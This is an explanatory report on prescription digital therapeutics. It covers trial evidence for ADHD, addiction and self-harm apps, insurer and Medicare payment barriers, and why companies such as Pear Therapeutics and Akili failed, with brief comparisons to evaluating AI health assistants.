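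Better evidence came from Japan, where the drug company Shionogi had licensed the game. In its first trial, 108 children played the game and 107 used a simpler app in which they only steered or only tapped. Another 46 children, who were not randomly assigned, continued their existing care. After six weeks, doctors' ratings of inattention had fallen by 4.6 points with the game, 3.9 with the simpler app and 1.7 with existing care. The difference between the two apps was not statistically significant.

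Shionogi then ran a second trial without a sham. It assigned 109 children to the game and 55 to usual care, and everyone knew which treatment each child received. Inattention fell by 4.4 points with the game and by 1.5 with usual care, a highly significant difference. The children given the game improved about as much as those in the first trial, but the comparison group improved far less than the first trial's had. The teachers' ratings showed no significant difference between the groups in inattention or any other symptom.

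PMDA asked Shionogi about the lack of a sham control. Shionogi answered that simple tapping and stepping can activate the part of the brain involved in ADHD, so its simple app may have been a weak treatment rather than a true placebo. It also said no suitable sham was possible, and argued that the children had improved by more than the 0.5 to 3.2 points typical of placebo groups in ADHD drug trials.

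The last argument is weak, because children who used the simple app improved by 3.9 points, which is also above that range. The simple app may work, in which case doing two tasks at once, the feature Akili built its product around, adds little. Otherwise, games produce larger placebo effects than pills do, and most of the improvement was a placebo effect. The trial could still have missed an advantage of up to 1.9 points for Akili's product.

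PMDA accepted that it could not rule out a placebo effect. It still recommended approval, partly because the game posed no obvious risk. It also described the teachers' ratings as consistent with the doctors', which is generous, because the teachers' ratings pointed toward a benefit but were also compatible with no effect.

Albitar and colleagues cite more favorable evidence from a meta-analysis of 14 randomized trials of game-based treatments for ADHD, including EndeavorRx. Parents and teachers reported fewer symptoms with the games than in comparison groups, but medication worked better. Because the analysis pools different games, it supports game-based treatment in general more than EndeavorRx in particular.

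### An online course after which self-harm rose

A trial of online skills training gives a reason to doubt that an app that fails to help is harmless, even if its content comes from a proven therapy. *Effect of offering care management or online dialectical behavior therapy skills training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) reports on the trial, which included 18,882 outpatients in four US health systems who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine depression questionnaire.

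The training was a short interactive course in skills from dialectical behavior therapy, an established treatment for people who harm themselves, with reminders and encouraging messages from a coach. It was not a prescription digital therapeutic. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the trial's protocol, describes how the investigators randomly assigned people to be offered the course, to be offered help from a care manager, or not to be contacted. Everyone kept access to their usual care. The investigators then looked for self-harm in medical records, insurance claims and death records.

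The risk of self-harm did not differ significantly between people offered a care manager and people in usual care, but it was significantly higher among people offered the skills course. Under a broader definition of self-harm, the risk in the skills course group was about 17% higher than in usual care, but the result was also consistent with no increase. The evidence that the course failed to prevent self-harm is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it increased self-harm.

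Nobody knows why the risk rose. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center notes in *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* that few people engaged much with either program, and the trial measured the effect of being offered the course, not of completing it. Some patients may have found an online course a discouraging response to suicidal thoughts, or put off seeking other help, but this is speculation. In their article, quoted in Psychiatric News (2022), Simon and colleagues wrote that the findings were no argument against efforts to identify people at risk. They concluded that these low-intensity versions of the two programs did not work.

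A panel of experts reviewing the course beforehand could have checked that it taught the skills correctly and gave no dangerous advice, and would probably have approved it. But they could not have seen what thousands of people would do after being offered it, or what the same people would have done without the offer. The patients' therapists could not have seen this either. Everyone in the trial was already at risk of self-harm, so no single case would have seemed to be caused by the course. The increase became visible only when investigators counted cases in large, randomly assigned groups. Expert ratings of an AI assistant's answers have the same limitation.

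The result means that good content is not enough evidence of safety, at least for people at high risk. It doesn't suggest that therapy apps in general are dangerous. These patients had not asked for a course, whereas a patient with a prescribed app has usually discussed it with a clinician.

### Drop-out and falling use

Many patients stop using digital therapeutics before finishing the program. In the reSET trial, patients completed an average of 36.6 of the 62 lessons, according to a summary in *Online Intervention as Strategy to Reach Men*. *Acceptability and effectiveness of a web-based psychosocial intervention*, an analysis of the same trial, reports that the investigators had asked for at least 48. Once reSET was on the market, a study of 602 patients found that 52% completed all the core lessons. Of 3,144 reSET-O patients, 49% completed all the lessons.

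Use was higher in the EndeavorRx trial, where children played 83 of 100 expected sessions on average. But that trial lasted only four weeks, and enthusiasm may fade later. In Shionogi's second trial, investigators checked for addiction by asking the children whether they wanted to play for longer. They found no sign of addiction, and the share of children who said yes fell from 21% after two weeks to 11% after six.

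The same trial then offered everyone a further six weeks with the game. Of the children who had first received usual care, 93% took up the offer, compared with 69% of those who had already played. Most of the other players didn't agree to continue. They may have been bored, or satisfied with what they had gained, but a treatment that loses nearly a third of its users between courses will be hard to use for a long-term condition.

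Drop-out also distorts results, because the people who leave are often those who are doing badly. The makers of reSET-O reported that 66% of patients were abstinent during the last four weeks of treatment when they counted missing drug tests as positive, and 91% when they left out the missing data. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two.

Investigators usually do an intention-to-treat analysis, which includes everyone they assigned to a group, even those who quit. But makers don't always use the term strictly. The trial of the attention game Prismira enrolled 560 adults, but its "intention-to-treat" population included only the 456 who finished treatment and came to the final assessment. The main result left out nearly a fifth of the participants.

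Looking only at the people who used a product most can also mislead. NightWare, a watch-based treatment for nightmares, did not beat its sham in the full trial, but it did among frequent users whom the investigators picked out afterwards. People who wear a device every night may be more motivated or less ill than those who rarely wear it. Once investigators select participants by use, the groups no longer differ by chance alone.

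We know less about why people stop. *Sentiment and Thematic Analysis of User Reviews for FDA-Cleared Prescription Digital Therapeutics* (Lakhan, 2025) collected 247 app-store reviews of seven products and found that 62.3% were negative. People complained of crashes, boredom and activation codes that didn't work. Those who write reviews are not typical users, and half of the reviews were of EndeavorRx. Still, such problems can easily go unnoticed in a trial, because trial staff are there to help people log in.

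### Who ran the trials, and what they recorded about harm

Makers paid for most of these studies. Akili sponsored the EndeavorRx trial. Most of the people who wrote the Rejoyn trial paper worked for the product's two developers, and one of the main studies of reSET-O in ordinary practice was written entirely by employees or contractors of Pear. Some company involvement is unavoidable, because a company has to test its product before it can sell it. Sponsors also published disappointing results, including those for Rejoyn and NightWare. The bigger worry is that a maker chooses the comparison group, the main measure and the length of the trial, and can favor its product with each choice without misreporting anything.

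The same problem can affect reviews of the evidence. In *The Composite Digital Therapeutic Index (cDTI)*, Lakhan (2025), who works for the company that makes the migraine app CT-132, proposed a single score for digital therapeutics. The score multiplies the size of a product's effect by the share of the program that patients completed, a grade for trial quality and a factor for safety. Lakhan chose both the formula and the product to compare with CT-132, which was reSET-O. CT-132 scored 0.296 and reSET-O scored 0.023.

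Lakhan's criticisms of reSET-O are still worth taking seriously. Its trial compared it with usual care, found no significant difference on the main measure and did not report harms systematically. Lakhan had no safety figures for his formula, so he assumed a penalty of 20%.

Even when investigators record harms, the rates vary between trials. In the first EndeavorRx trial, 3% of the children who played the game became more easily frustrated. In another American trial, with no comparison group and two courses of treatment, 13% did. The longer treatment may explain the difference, or the staff may have asked about frustration differently. Investigators judged all of these effects mild or moderate.

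Slower or less direct harms are harder to find. PMDA noted that neither Japanese trial had measured whether the game made children more dependent on their phones, and that no child had used it for more than 12 weeks. Trials also rarely record whether a family delayed another treatment while waiting for an app to work.

Even less information reaches regulators after a product goes on sale. Xia and colleagues write that makers in the United States must report deaths and serious injuries, but that the FDA gives no clear guidance on milder problems and leaves clinicians to report them voluntarily. Akili had sent the FDA no reports of harm or malfunction from EndeavorRx's launch in 2020 up to the time of PMDA's review. The FDA's public database held one voluntary report about the game, a complaint that it didn't work. By May 2025, Lakhan had found 81 negative reviews of it in the app stores.

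## Why insurers were slow to pay for authorized products

FDA authorization lets a company sell a digital therapeutic, but it does not require any insurer to pay for it. In the United States, a treatment usually also needs a legal benefit category, a billing code, a coverage decision and a price before an insurer pays for it.

A benefit category is a kind of care that the law allows a public insurer to pay for. Congress has listed Medicare's categories, which include hospital stays, doctors' services and equipment such as wheelchairs. Clinics and pharmacies use billing codes to report what they supplied to the insurer. In a coverage decision, the insurer chooses which products it will pay for and for which patients. The price comes last, and private insurers usually negotiate it.

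Medicare has no authority to cover prescription digital therapeutics under its existing categories, as Fierce Healthcare's *Access to Prescription Digital Therapeutics Act reintroduced in Congress* explains. Private insurers can cover them without permission from Congress, but Tai and colleagues note that they often wait to see what Medicare does with a new kind of treatment. The gap in Medicare law therefore also delayed payment for younger patients, even though the law was written mainly for older Americans.

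Medicaid, which the states run with federal help for people on low incomes, was more open. Medicaid contracts brought in most of Pear's revenue. But Pear had to win them state by state, and its chief executive wanted a federal benefit category for Medicaid as well.

### Software as a drug, a device or a service

Without a category of their own, makers tried to fit their products into the existing ones. Tai and colleagues describe several attempts.

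Many makers preferred to be paid like sellers of branded drugs, with a separate drug code and price for each product. This meant dealing with pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that decide which drugs a health plan covers and negotiate rebates from manufacturers. These companies were slow to take up software. Some patients also have a separate plan for mental health care, so a maker could persuade a patient's medical insurer and still have to persuade another company.

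Makers could also bill for their products as medical equipment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, created a general code for a course of FDA-cleared digital behavioral therapy. The code left little room for different prices, so a maker with two large trials could hardly charge more than a maker with a single small trial. It also didn't guarantee Medicare coverage.

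A third option was to supply the app as part of a clinician's service, such as remote patient monitoring. Insurers already paid for these services, though less generously than for branded drugs. But the clinician had to spend time on every patient, and software was attractive partly because it could save that time.

Makers could also skip insurers and charge patients. Somryst cost about $899, and people compared it with sleep apps that were cheap or free.

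### What insurers wanted to know

The FDA judges a product against its label or its predicate and doesn't consider price. An insurer that pays for an app has less to spend on other care, so it has to ask different questions.

The first is whether the app is better than what patients already get. For insomnia or anxiety, the alternatives include a therapist, a drug and a cheaper app. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *What Does Pear Therapeutics’ Bankruptcy Mean for PDTs?* (2023), the consultant Tom Cassels points out that people can also learn cognitive behavioral therapy from a book. An insurer can't learn from a trial against a waitlist or a sham app whether the product beats any of these.

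Insurers also want to know how long the benefit lasts, because a patient who relapses in month four will need treatment again. They ask whether the results apply to their own members, who may be older, poorer or sicker than the volunteers in a trial. And they ask whether patients who use the app need less care of other kinds, and whether that saves more than the app costs.

Some insurers cited insufficient evidence as their reason for refusing to pay. Healthcare Brew's *Now that digital therapeutics have Medicare coverage, the real test begins* (2025) reports that Aetna put many digital mental health treatments on its list of "experimental, investigational, or unproven" products. Another insurer, Triple-S, calls digital therapies for substance use investigational and says there isn't enough evidence that they improve health overall. The FDA had considered a different question, so neither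 insurer was contradicting it.

### The 2020 assessment of reSET-O

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a nonprofit that assesses whether treatments are worth their price, asked these questions about three apps for opioid use disorder. No insurer or drug company funded the work. ICER's report, *Digital Health Technologies as an Adjunct to Medication Assisted Therapy* (Tice, Whittington and colleagues, 2020), covered Connections, DynamiCare and Pear's reSET-O. All three were meant for people already taking medication, the most effective treatment for their addiction.

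They found no randomized trial of any of the apps. The best evidence for reSET-O was a 2014 trial of the therapy program Pear based it on. Both groups in that trial took buprenorphine, a medication for opioid dependence, and both could earn rewards, so it was a fairer test of the therapy lessons than the reSET trial had been. The main measure, days of continuous abstinence, did not differ significantly between the groups. Fewer people dropped out with the program (20%) than without it (36%). But in another study of the same therapy, which followed patients for a year, 38.8% of each group dropped out.

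Patients' organizations told ICER that people in recovery want a job, a home and their relationships back. None of the studies measured these outcomes. Staying in treatment was a reasonable surrogate for them, since people who stay six months or more tend to do better. But the trial with the lower drop-out rate was too short to show whether the program kept people in treatment that long, and the year-long study found no sign that it did.

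Tice and colleagues then estimated the health benefit insurers would get for their money, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poor health counts as less. Pear told them that reSET-O cost $1,219 after discounts. Savings on other care over five years reduced the net cost to $774 per patient. The average patient gained about 0.0064 QALYs, or a little over two days of full health, so reSET-O cost about $121,500 per QALY gained.

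American analysts often judge treatments against thresholds of $50,000, $100,000 and $150,000 per QALY. By those standards, reSET-O was expensive for its benefit, but not extremely so. Pear could have met the $100,000 threshold by cutting the price to $1,080, and the $50,000 threshold by cutting it to $760.

The estimate, however, depended almost entirely on how well reSET-O kept people in treatment. In the trial, patients using reSET-O had 2.3 times the comparison group's odds of staying, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.60. If the true ratio was 2.0 or less, the cost rose above $150,000 per QALY, as it did in nearly 40% of the simulations. Tice and colleagues acknowledged that their assumptions favored reSET-O.

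In November 2020, a panel of 13 independent experts and patient advocates voted 10 to 3 that the evidence was not adequate to show that adding reSET-O to standard care improved health. They voted 13 to 0 that the evidence for each of the other apps was inadequate. Eight panelists rated reSET-O as low value for money at its price at the time, and five rated it as intermediate.

Tice and colleagues thought the app was unlikely to hurt anyone and might bring some extra benefit, though nobody had yet demonstrated it. They asked makers for at least good observational studies with a suitable comparison group, and said many products should go through randomized trials. They also told makers to be ready to show insurers how long the benefits last, how the product affects clinicians' time and the use of other care, and whether the results hold in different health systems.

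Pear's answer was that reSET-O saved money. In *Pear's reSET-O DTx lowers costs, enhances quality of life in new study*, Olsen reports on a Pear-funded analysis, which found that adding reSET-O to usual treatment lowered costs by $1,014 over 12 weeks and added 0.003 QALYs, about one day of full health. The two analyses cover different periods, but both put the health gain at a couple of days at most. They differ mainly on whether patients who use the app need much less other care. A randomized trial that tracked hospital visits could have settled this and would have been more convincing than either model.

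### Medicare finds a way around the law

CMS could not create a new benefit category without Congress, but it could pay for an app as a supply that a clinician uses in a service Medicare already covers. It began doing this on January 1, 2025, with three billing codes for what it calls digital mental health treatment.

Noridian, one of the regional contractors that process Medicare claims, explains Medicare's payment terms in its guide *Understanding Digital Mental Health Treatments*. The clinician must order an FDA-cleared device and use it alongside behavioral health care the patient is already getting. Code G0552 covers the app and help with getting started, while G0553 and G0554 cover the clinician's time managing the treatment each month. In 2025, Medicare paid about $20 for each 20 minutes of this time, according to the medical coding organization AAPC.

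CMS left the price of the app to its regional contractors instead of setting a national one. According to Healthcare Brew's *Data shows growing use of new Medicare codes for digital therapeutics* (2025), this put clinicians off because a clinic has to buy the app first and claim the money back later, and it may not know how much it will get. Listed prices run from about $200 to $400, so buying the app is a real risk for a therapist in a small practice. Many of the people who could use the Medicare codes, such as psychologists and social workers, had also never prescribed anything before.

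The codes also left out many products. AMCP (2025), the professional body for managed-care pharmacists, complained that apps for diabetes, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic pain did not qualify. CMS extended the codes to ADHD devices for 2026, according to its *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary*. The law firm Sidley (2025) reports that CMS declined to include devices for gastrointestinal conditions and fibromyalgia, though it may consider them later.

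The claims data show very little use. Clinicians used the codes for 99 patients in the first quarter of 2025, and by the end of September the total was 446 patients and 897 visits. A manager at Komodo Health described this to Healthcare Brew as "a clear inflection point", but use had grown from almost nothing. For comparison, the Peterson Center on Healthcare (2025), a nonprofit that works on the quality and cost of care, assumed in a forecast that about 16,700 of every million people on Medicare would use an app for depression or anxiety.

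CMS told Healthcare Brew that it lacked "sufficient, standardized data" to set a national price. It won't set one until more clinicians use the codes, but clinicians hesitate to use them when they don't know the price.

Makers have asked CMS to intervene. In its recommendations for 2027, ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, wrote that Medicare's contractors were slow to set prices and still questioned whether to cover the apps. It asked CMS to tell the contractors that FDA clearance establishes clinical effectiveness. A national instruction would help with the delays, but this one would overstate what clearance means. The FDA cleared Rejoyn after the app narrowly missed its main goal in a trial, and contractors have good reason to ask about that result.

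CMS listed no change to the codes in its July 2026 fact sheet, *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026), but it did ask for advice on how to pay for technology in primary care. Landi (2026) reports in *CMS finalizes steeper Medicare physician pay cuts for 2027* that in November CMS finalized deeper cuts to doctors' pay than it had proposed. CMS calculates the fees for managing digital treatment the same way as other doctors' fees, so those fees will probably shrink a little too.

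### The bill in Congress

The *Access to Prescription Digital Therapeutics Act* would fix the legal problem by creating a benefit category in Medicare and Medicaid and requiring CMS to give products their own codes and work out how to pay for them. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025, and it went to the Senate Finance Committee, according to the U.S. Congress record. The new category was due to start on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). It did not start then, and in April 2026 ATA Action was still asking CMS to explain to Congress why the law was necessary.

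An earlier version of the bill had stalled over its cost. Some legislators feared that Medicare would spend tens of billions of dollars, and the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, declined to give an estimate because it didn't know how to model such new treatments. Supporters now point to Germany, which spent only €234 million on digital therapeutics in four years.

A benefit category would let Medicare pay for products that the current codes don't cover, but it wouldn't determine which of them are worth paying for.

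### No way to pay, or too little evidence?

Makers tend to say insurers had no mechanism to pay for digital therapeutics, while many insurers say the evidence was too weak. The 22 pharmacists and insurance representatives in a 2024 study described by Healthcare Brew were waiting for more evidence or a clearer route to payment.

Somryst is the best argument for the makers' explanation. Its evidence was among the strongest in the field, and stronger than reSET-O's, but Tai and colleagues report that it had even less success with insurers than Pear's addiction products. The strength of the evidence can't explain that difference, but states may have been more willing to take a chance on addiction treatment during an opioid crisis, while people with insomnia had plenty of cheaper options.

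The legal obstacle in Medicare was also real. No trial, however good, could have created a benefit category.

But private insurers were free to pay all along, and a few signed agreements with makers. Others reviewed the products and refused, publishing reasons that concerned the evidence. ICER, which had no claims to pay, reached a similar view of reSET-O. When Medicare introduced its codes, clinicians hardly used them. However, Medicare left the price open and made clinicians pay up front, so the codes have not yet been a fair test of whether the lack of a payment mechanism was the main problem.

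Both explanations leave out price. The Peterson Center estimated that a Medicare patient who adds a prescription app to therapy for depression or anxiety would need $358 less in other care over a year. If the app cost $200 and the clinician's time cost $80, Medicare would save $78 per user, and it would roughly break even if the app cost $270. The estimate is based on studies that link symptom scores to health costs rather than on the bills of people who used the apps. The savings would also disappear if patients needed a second course in the same year. Still, the estimate suggests that an insurer could accept modest evidence for an app priced at $200 and reasonably reject the same evidence at $1,219, the price of reSET-O, though that app treats a different and more dangerous condition.

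ATA Action argues that prices should reflect what makers spend on trials and FDA compliance. The Peterson Center wants payment to follow clinical value. Makers need some way to recover the cost of trials, or they will stop running them. But an insurer's members benefit only if a treatment works, however much its trials cost, so the Peterson Center has the better principle.

The Peterson Center also found meaningful improvements in depression among people who were not in therapy and used self-guided programs without FDA clearance. Employers and health plans can buy these programs for about $24 per member per year. If much of the benefit comes from attention and expectation, as the trials with sham apps suggest, an insurer can get a good part of that benefit from a cheaper product. Medicare's delay was mostly due to the law, while other insurers' reluctance had more to do with evidence and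 price.

### The same questions for buyers of AI tools

A hospital considering buying an AI assistant is in much the same position as these insurers. The Peterson Center warns that no recognized authority is responsible for assessing how well digital health tools work and how they affect spending, so organizations often buy them without clear evidence that patients benefit.

Suppose a clinic wants an AI assistant to draft replies to patients' messages. FDA authorization would mean that the maker may sell the product for that use, and a high score on a medical benchmark would mean that the model answers a fixed set of questions well. But the clinic's nurses already answer messages, so the clinic needs to know what the assistant would add. Patients might get the right care sooner, or the nurses might spend as long checking drafts as they now spend writing replies. The answer could differ between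 a clinic with two nurses and one with twenty, even if both use the same model.

Most people who use a general-purpose assistant have no insurer or hospital to ask these questions for them. They sign up in a few minutes, often for free, so they have little financial reason to look for evidence first.

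## Why companies with authorized products failed

Insurers' reluctance to pay only partly explains why several makers of digital therapeutics closed. Pear Therapeutics, valued at about $1.6 billion when it went public in 2021, was bankrupt by April 2023. Its accounts show that it would have lost a lot of money even if insurers had paid for every patient.

### From $1.6 billion to $6 million

Corey McCann, a physician-scientist who had worked in venture capital, founded Pear in 2013 with three others. Tai and colleagues write that he wanted to turn software into something like a drug, and that the company's name refers to the pairing of software and drugs. Pear planned to move quickly from one product to a large portfolio, whose combined sales would help cover its costs.

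Pear went public by merging with a listed company that existed only to buy another business. BioWorld reported that Pear expected the merger to bring in $400 million. Pear received $175.3 million in cash, according to its annual report, which Tai and colleagues quote. It still kept hiring in the first half of 2022. It then cut about 85 jobs in two rounds, according to Fierce Biotech's *Cut to the core*.

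Pear filed its 2022 annual report, *Form 10-K* (2023), on March 31, 2023, and filed for bankruptcy a week later. According to ElevenFlo's summary of the court papers, the company had failed to raise enough money to keep operating. It had about $5.2 million in two bank accounts and owed $30 million on a loan secured by nearly everything it owned. About 170 employees lost their jobs, including McCann.

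Four companies bought Pear Therapeutics' assets for about $6 million in total, according to Hagen's *Pear Therapeutics assets sold for $6M at auction after bankruptcy*. Nox Health, a sleep technology company, paid $3.9 million for the insomnia app Somryst. Harvest Bio paid $2.03 million for the addiction apps reSET and reSET-O and several unfinished products. Click Therapeutics paid $70,000 for patents on Pear's software platform, and Welt paid $50,000 for Pear's migraine work. Somryst had done worse with insurers than the addiction apps, but it brought in nearly two-thirds of the money.

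### What became of 45,000 prescriptions

Pear earned money from a prescription only if a clinician wrote it, the patient filled it, and somebody paid. The prescription figures for 2022 are from *Digital Therapeutics Should Take A Playbook From Big Pharma*, by Heese, Offenhammer and Bäumler. The revenue and costs below are from Pear's annual report, as quoted by Tai and colleagues.

| Step in 2022 | Figure |
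|---|---|
| Prescriptions written | More than 45,000 |
| Prescriptions filled | About 22,500 (half) |
| Prescriptions paid for | About 9,200 (41% of those filled) |
| Product revenue | $10.4 million |
| Average payment | About $1,130 per paid prescription |
| Total revenue | $12.7 million |
| Research costs | $48 million |
| Selling, general and administrative costs | $79.6 million |
| Operating loss | $123.4 million |

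The average payment is product revenue divided by the number of paid prescriptions. It is approximate because most of Pear's revenue came from contracts with state Medicaid programs, which may not have paid for each prescription separately.

Pear was paid for about one prescription in five. Patients left some 22,500 prescriptions (50%) unfilled, and nobody paid for about 13,300 (59%) of those they did fill.

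Pear's costs were a larger problem than either unfilled or unpaid prescriptions. If insurers had paid for every filled prescription at the same average price, product revenue would have been about $25 million. If patients had also filled every prescription, it would have been about $51 million, still well below what Pear spent on sales and administration alone. To break even at its 2022 costs, Pear needed about 13 times the product revenue it had.

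Pear Therapeutics also collected less per prescription written as it grew. In the first quarter of 2022, patients filled about 57% of prescriptions and Pear collected payment for about half of those, at an average of $1,353, according to MedTech Dive. All three figures were lower for the full year. Clinicians wrote more than three times as many prescriptions in 2022 as in 2021, when Pear reported just over 14,000, but the additional ones seem to have been harder to get paid for. Late in 2022, Pear forecast 35,000 to 45,000 prescriptions and revenue of $14 million to $16 million, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Its revenue fell short of that forecast even though prescriptions exceeded theirs.

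### Akili, Better Therapeutics and Woebot

Akili, the maker of the attention game EndeavorRx, had far fewer prescriptions than Pear. In the last quarter of 2022, 801 clinicians wrote 1,801 prescriptions, and Akili's revenue was $111,000, according to MobiHealthNews' *Akili reports first public full-year earnings as it focuses on ADHD*. That is about $62 per prescription for a product with a list price of $450. The game brought in $323,000 for the whole year, as Casey notes in *Pear Bankruptcy Filing Highlights Reimbursement Barriers for Digital Therapeutics*. Akili lost $78.3 million that year, excluding a large accounting gain.

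In June 2023, Akili tried selling directly to patients by launching EndeavorOTC, a nonprescription version of EndeavorRx for adults, under the FDA's temporary pandemic policy. In three months, people downloaded it about 126,000 times, and 4,170 had active subscriptions, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. The subscriptions brought in $341,000, slightly more than EndeavorRx had earned in all of 2022.

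That September, Akili announced that it would give up the prescription model. HBW Insight's *Akili Turns Heel, Goes ‘All In’ On OTC Model* reports that its chief executive, Eddie Martucci, blamed "the friction of a prescription model" and insurers' reluctance. Quarterly revenue rose from $114,000 in the spring (Healthcare Brew, 2023) to $749,000 in the last quarter of the year. But operating expenses that quarter were $12.1 million, so revenue covered only about 6% of them. Virtual Therapeutics acquired Akili in July 2024.

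The FDA authorized AspyreRx, Better Therapeutics' app for type 2 diabetes, in 2023, and the company closed soon after. Even with authorization, it had to find clinicians to prescribe the app and insurers to cover it before its money ran out.

Woebot Health never received authorization. Its chatbot launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017 and guided people through conversations based on cognitive behavioral therapy. The company ran trials, and in 2021 the FDA gave its program for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up a review but doesn't permit sales. The apps it offered to the public did not need a prescription, and the Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* includes a notice that the FDA had not evaluated them. Woebot retired its app on June 30, 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

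Alison Darcy, Woebot's founder, blamed its shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, as Aguilar (2025) reports in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*. She also thought AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it, according to STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025). While Woebot was seeking FDA authorization, its largest competitors were offering assistants built on large language models, and by 2025 anyone could discuss their anxiety with one. The makers of these assistants needed no authorization as long as they made no medical claims.

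Darcy's account is plausible, but she has an obvious interest in blaming regulation. FDA clearance would not have guaranteed Woebot an income, just as it had not guaranteed one for Pear or Akili.

### Products that outlived their makers

Several authorized products now belong to other companies. When Lakhan checked in 2025, PursueCare owned reSET and reSET-O, Nox Health owned Somryst, and Click Therapeutics owned AspyreRx. The bowel-disorder app Parallel was no longer on sale.

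The new owners have a big advantage over the old ones because they didn't pay for the original research. Nox Health can make a profit on Somryst with sales that would have been far too small for Pear. Many companies in the market also have other income. PursueCare treats people with addiction and can offer reSET to its own patients. Otsuka, which sells the depression app Rejoyn, is a large drug company that can wait years for insurers to decide, while a start-up may have cash for only a few months.

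Big Health, which makes SleepioRx and DaylightRx, instead sold programs directly to employers and health plans and, as Tai and colleagues note, also worked with the National Health Service in Scotland. It added FDA-cleared prescription versions in 2024, when it already had other customers.

Click is closer to Pear's original model, with several products for different diseases. It is still bringing them to market, including the newly cleared Motivista, and it is too early to know whether prescription sales will cover its costs.

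### Which explanation fits best

McCann and Martucci both blamed insurers, which had made their products hard to sell. But Akili still lost money after it stopped relying on insurers. A willing payer doesn't guarantee a profit either. DarioHealth sells programs for diabetes and other conditions without a prescription, through employers and health plans that cover the cost. In 2022 it took in $27.7 million and lost $63.8 million.

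Some products may also have offered too little benefit. When Pear went bankrupt, McCann wrote that it had shown its products could save insurers money. Albitar and colleagues report a study of 602 reSET patients in which hospital visits fell by half in the six months after patients started, saving $3,591 per patient. But the study had no comparison group. People often start addiction treatment after a crisis, so their hospital visits would probably have fallen anyway, and insurers had good reason to be skeptical. Weak evidence can't explain Somryst's poor sales, though.

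Somryst cost far more than other sleep apps, and its price clearly put some buyers off. But a lower price alone would not have saved Pear. At $400 each, all 45,000 prescriptions would have brought in only $18 million, even if patients had filled every one and insurers had paid for them all. Akili effectively raised its price in 2022 by cutting the length of a prescription from 90 days to 30 while still charging $450. It told investors that the number of prescriptions dispensed fell by only 25%. This is weak evidence that families didn't mind the price, because Akili's revenue suggests that few of them paid it in full.

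The need for a prescription was a bigger obstacle for Akili than for Pear. Clinicians who prescribed EndeavorRx in the last quarter of 2022 wrote only about two prescriptions each, so most were probably trying it out. Clinicians wrote more prescriptions for Pear's products than the company had forecast, and its main difficulties came after the prescriptions were written.

Cheap or free alternatives probably hurt Somryst and Woebot most. They may also help explain why only about one in 30 EndeavorOTC downloads led to an active subscription, though most people who download a free app never pay for it. They explain less about reSET-O, which patients used alongside medication and clinic visits.

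Early spending is the best explanation for Pear's failure. The company spent more than $6 on sales and administration for every dollar of revenue, while its market depended on decisions by Congress and dozens of state governments. With a smaller staff, it could have lasted longer on the same sales. But waiting for Medicare might not have helped much, because clinicians used the new Medicare codes for only a few hundred patients in the first nine months. By comparison, Pear had been paid for about 9,200 prescriptions in 2022.

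Spending doesn't explain why demand was so low, and no single explanation fits all four companies. Pear built a large business before it had enough paying customers. Akili bypassed insurers and prescribers, but too few people wanted to pay for its game. Woebot couldn't afford the authorization process. Too little is public about Better Therapeutics' finances to say which problem was decisive.

Pear's failure also hurt other makers. Xia and colleagues report that Oklahoma's Medicaid program became more cautious about digital therapeutics because it worried about their stability. The concern is reasonable because patients can lose a treatment when the company running it closes. A generic drug may have several manufacturers, but usually only one company can keep a prescription app running.

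### Sales are a poor guide to whether a treatment works

Pear failed because of payment rules, unfilled prescriptions and its own spending, and a very effective app could have failed for the same reasons. Pear's debts and staffing levels had nothing to do with its trial results, and Somryst worked as well after the bankruptcy as before.

Commercial success is also poor evidence that a product works. Akili's quarterly revenue rose more than sixfold in 2023 because it changed how it sold its game. It had not shown that the game worked any better, and its trial in adults had no comparison group. Investors can also value a company highly after one of its products disappoints. In January 2021, the drug company Novartis published a trial of Pear's schizophrenia app with 112 people. The app did no better than a placebo app on any measure, though McCann blamed irregularities in the trial. Later that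 year, Pear went public at a valuation of about $1.6 billion.

Commercial data can still be useful. If half of patients never fill their prescriptions, that half can't benefit, however good the trial results were. When an insurer examines the trials and refuses to pay, its reasons may also be worth reading. A company's share price or bankruptcy adds very little to this evidence.

The same applies to AI assistants. Hundreds of millions of people may use one because it is convenient, free or good at writing emails. Its popularity does not show that it helps those who ask it about depression.

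### Why makers avoid medical claims

Other companies could learn from these failures that it was safer not to make a medical claim. A company can usually put an app in an app store without clinical data, FDA clearance or an insurer's agreement if it says the app helps people feel calmer, rather than that it treats generalized anxiety disorder. Apps making either claim may contain much the same exercises, and someone looking for help may not notice the difference in wording.

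The company that makes the weaker claim can also reach far more people. EndeavorOTC shows how much easier it is to reach people without prescribers, although it was not a wellness product, since Akili sold it for ADHD and applied for FDA clearance. It had about 70 times as many downloads in its first three months as EndeavorRx had prescriptions in the last quarter of 2022. A free download is a much smaller commitment than a prescription, but EndeavorOTC also had more than twice as many active subscriptions as EndeavorRx had prescriptions.

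Trials are risky for a company as well as expensive. Pear's schizophrenia app failed to beat a placebo app, and Rejoyn narrowly missed the main goal of its trial. A company that never tests its wellness app can't get a result like that, so its product may look better to customers than a rival product with a modest published benefit.

If companies can earn more by avoiding medical claims, fewer of them will run the trials that could show which apps work. Wellness apps may still be useful, and their makers may be honest. Some of them never intended to treat an illness.

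Avoiding the claim doesn't stop ill people from using a product, however. Yara AI, a small company whose chatbot offered support for mental wellness, closed in 2025. Its founder, Joe Braidwood, told Fortune (2025) that the company had run out of money in July, and that his safety concerns had made him reluctant to pitch to an interested investor. The underlying language model was poor at tracking how a user changed over time, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). The chatbot therefore had difficulty judging whether someone needed more help than it could give.

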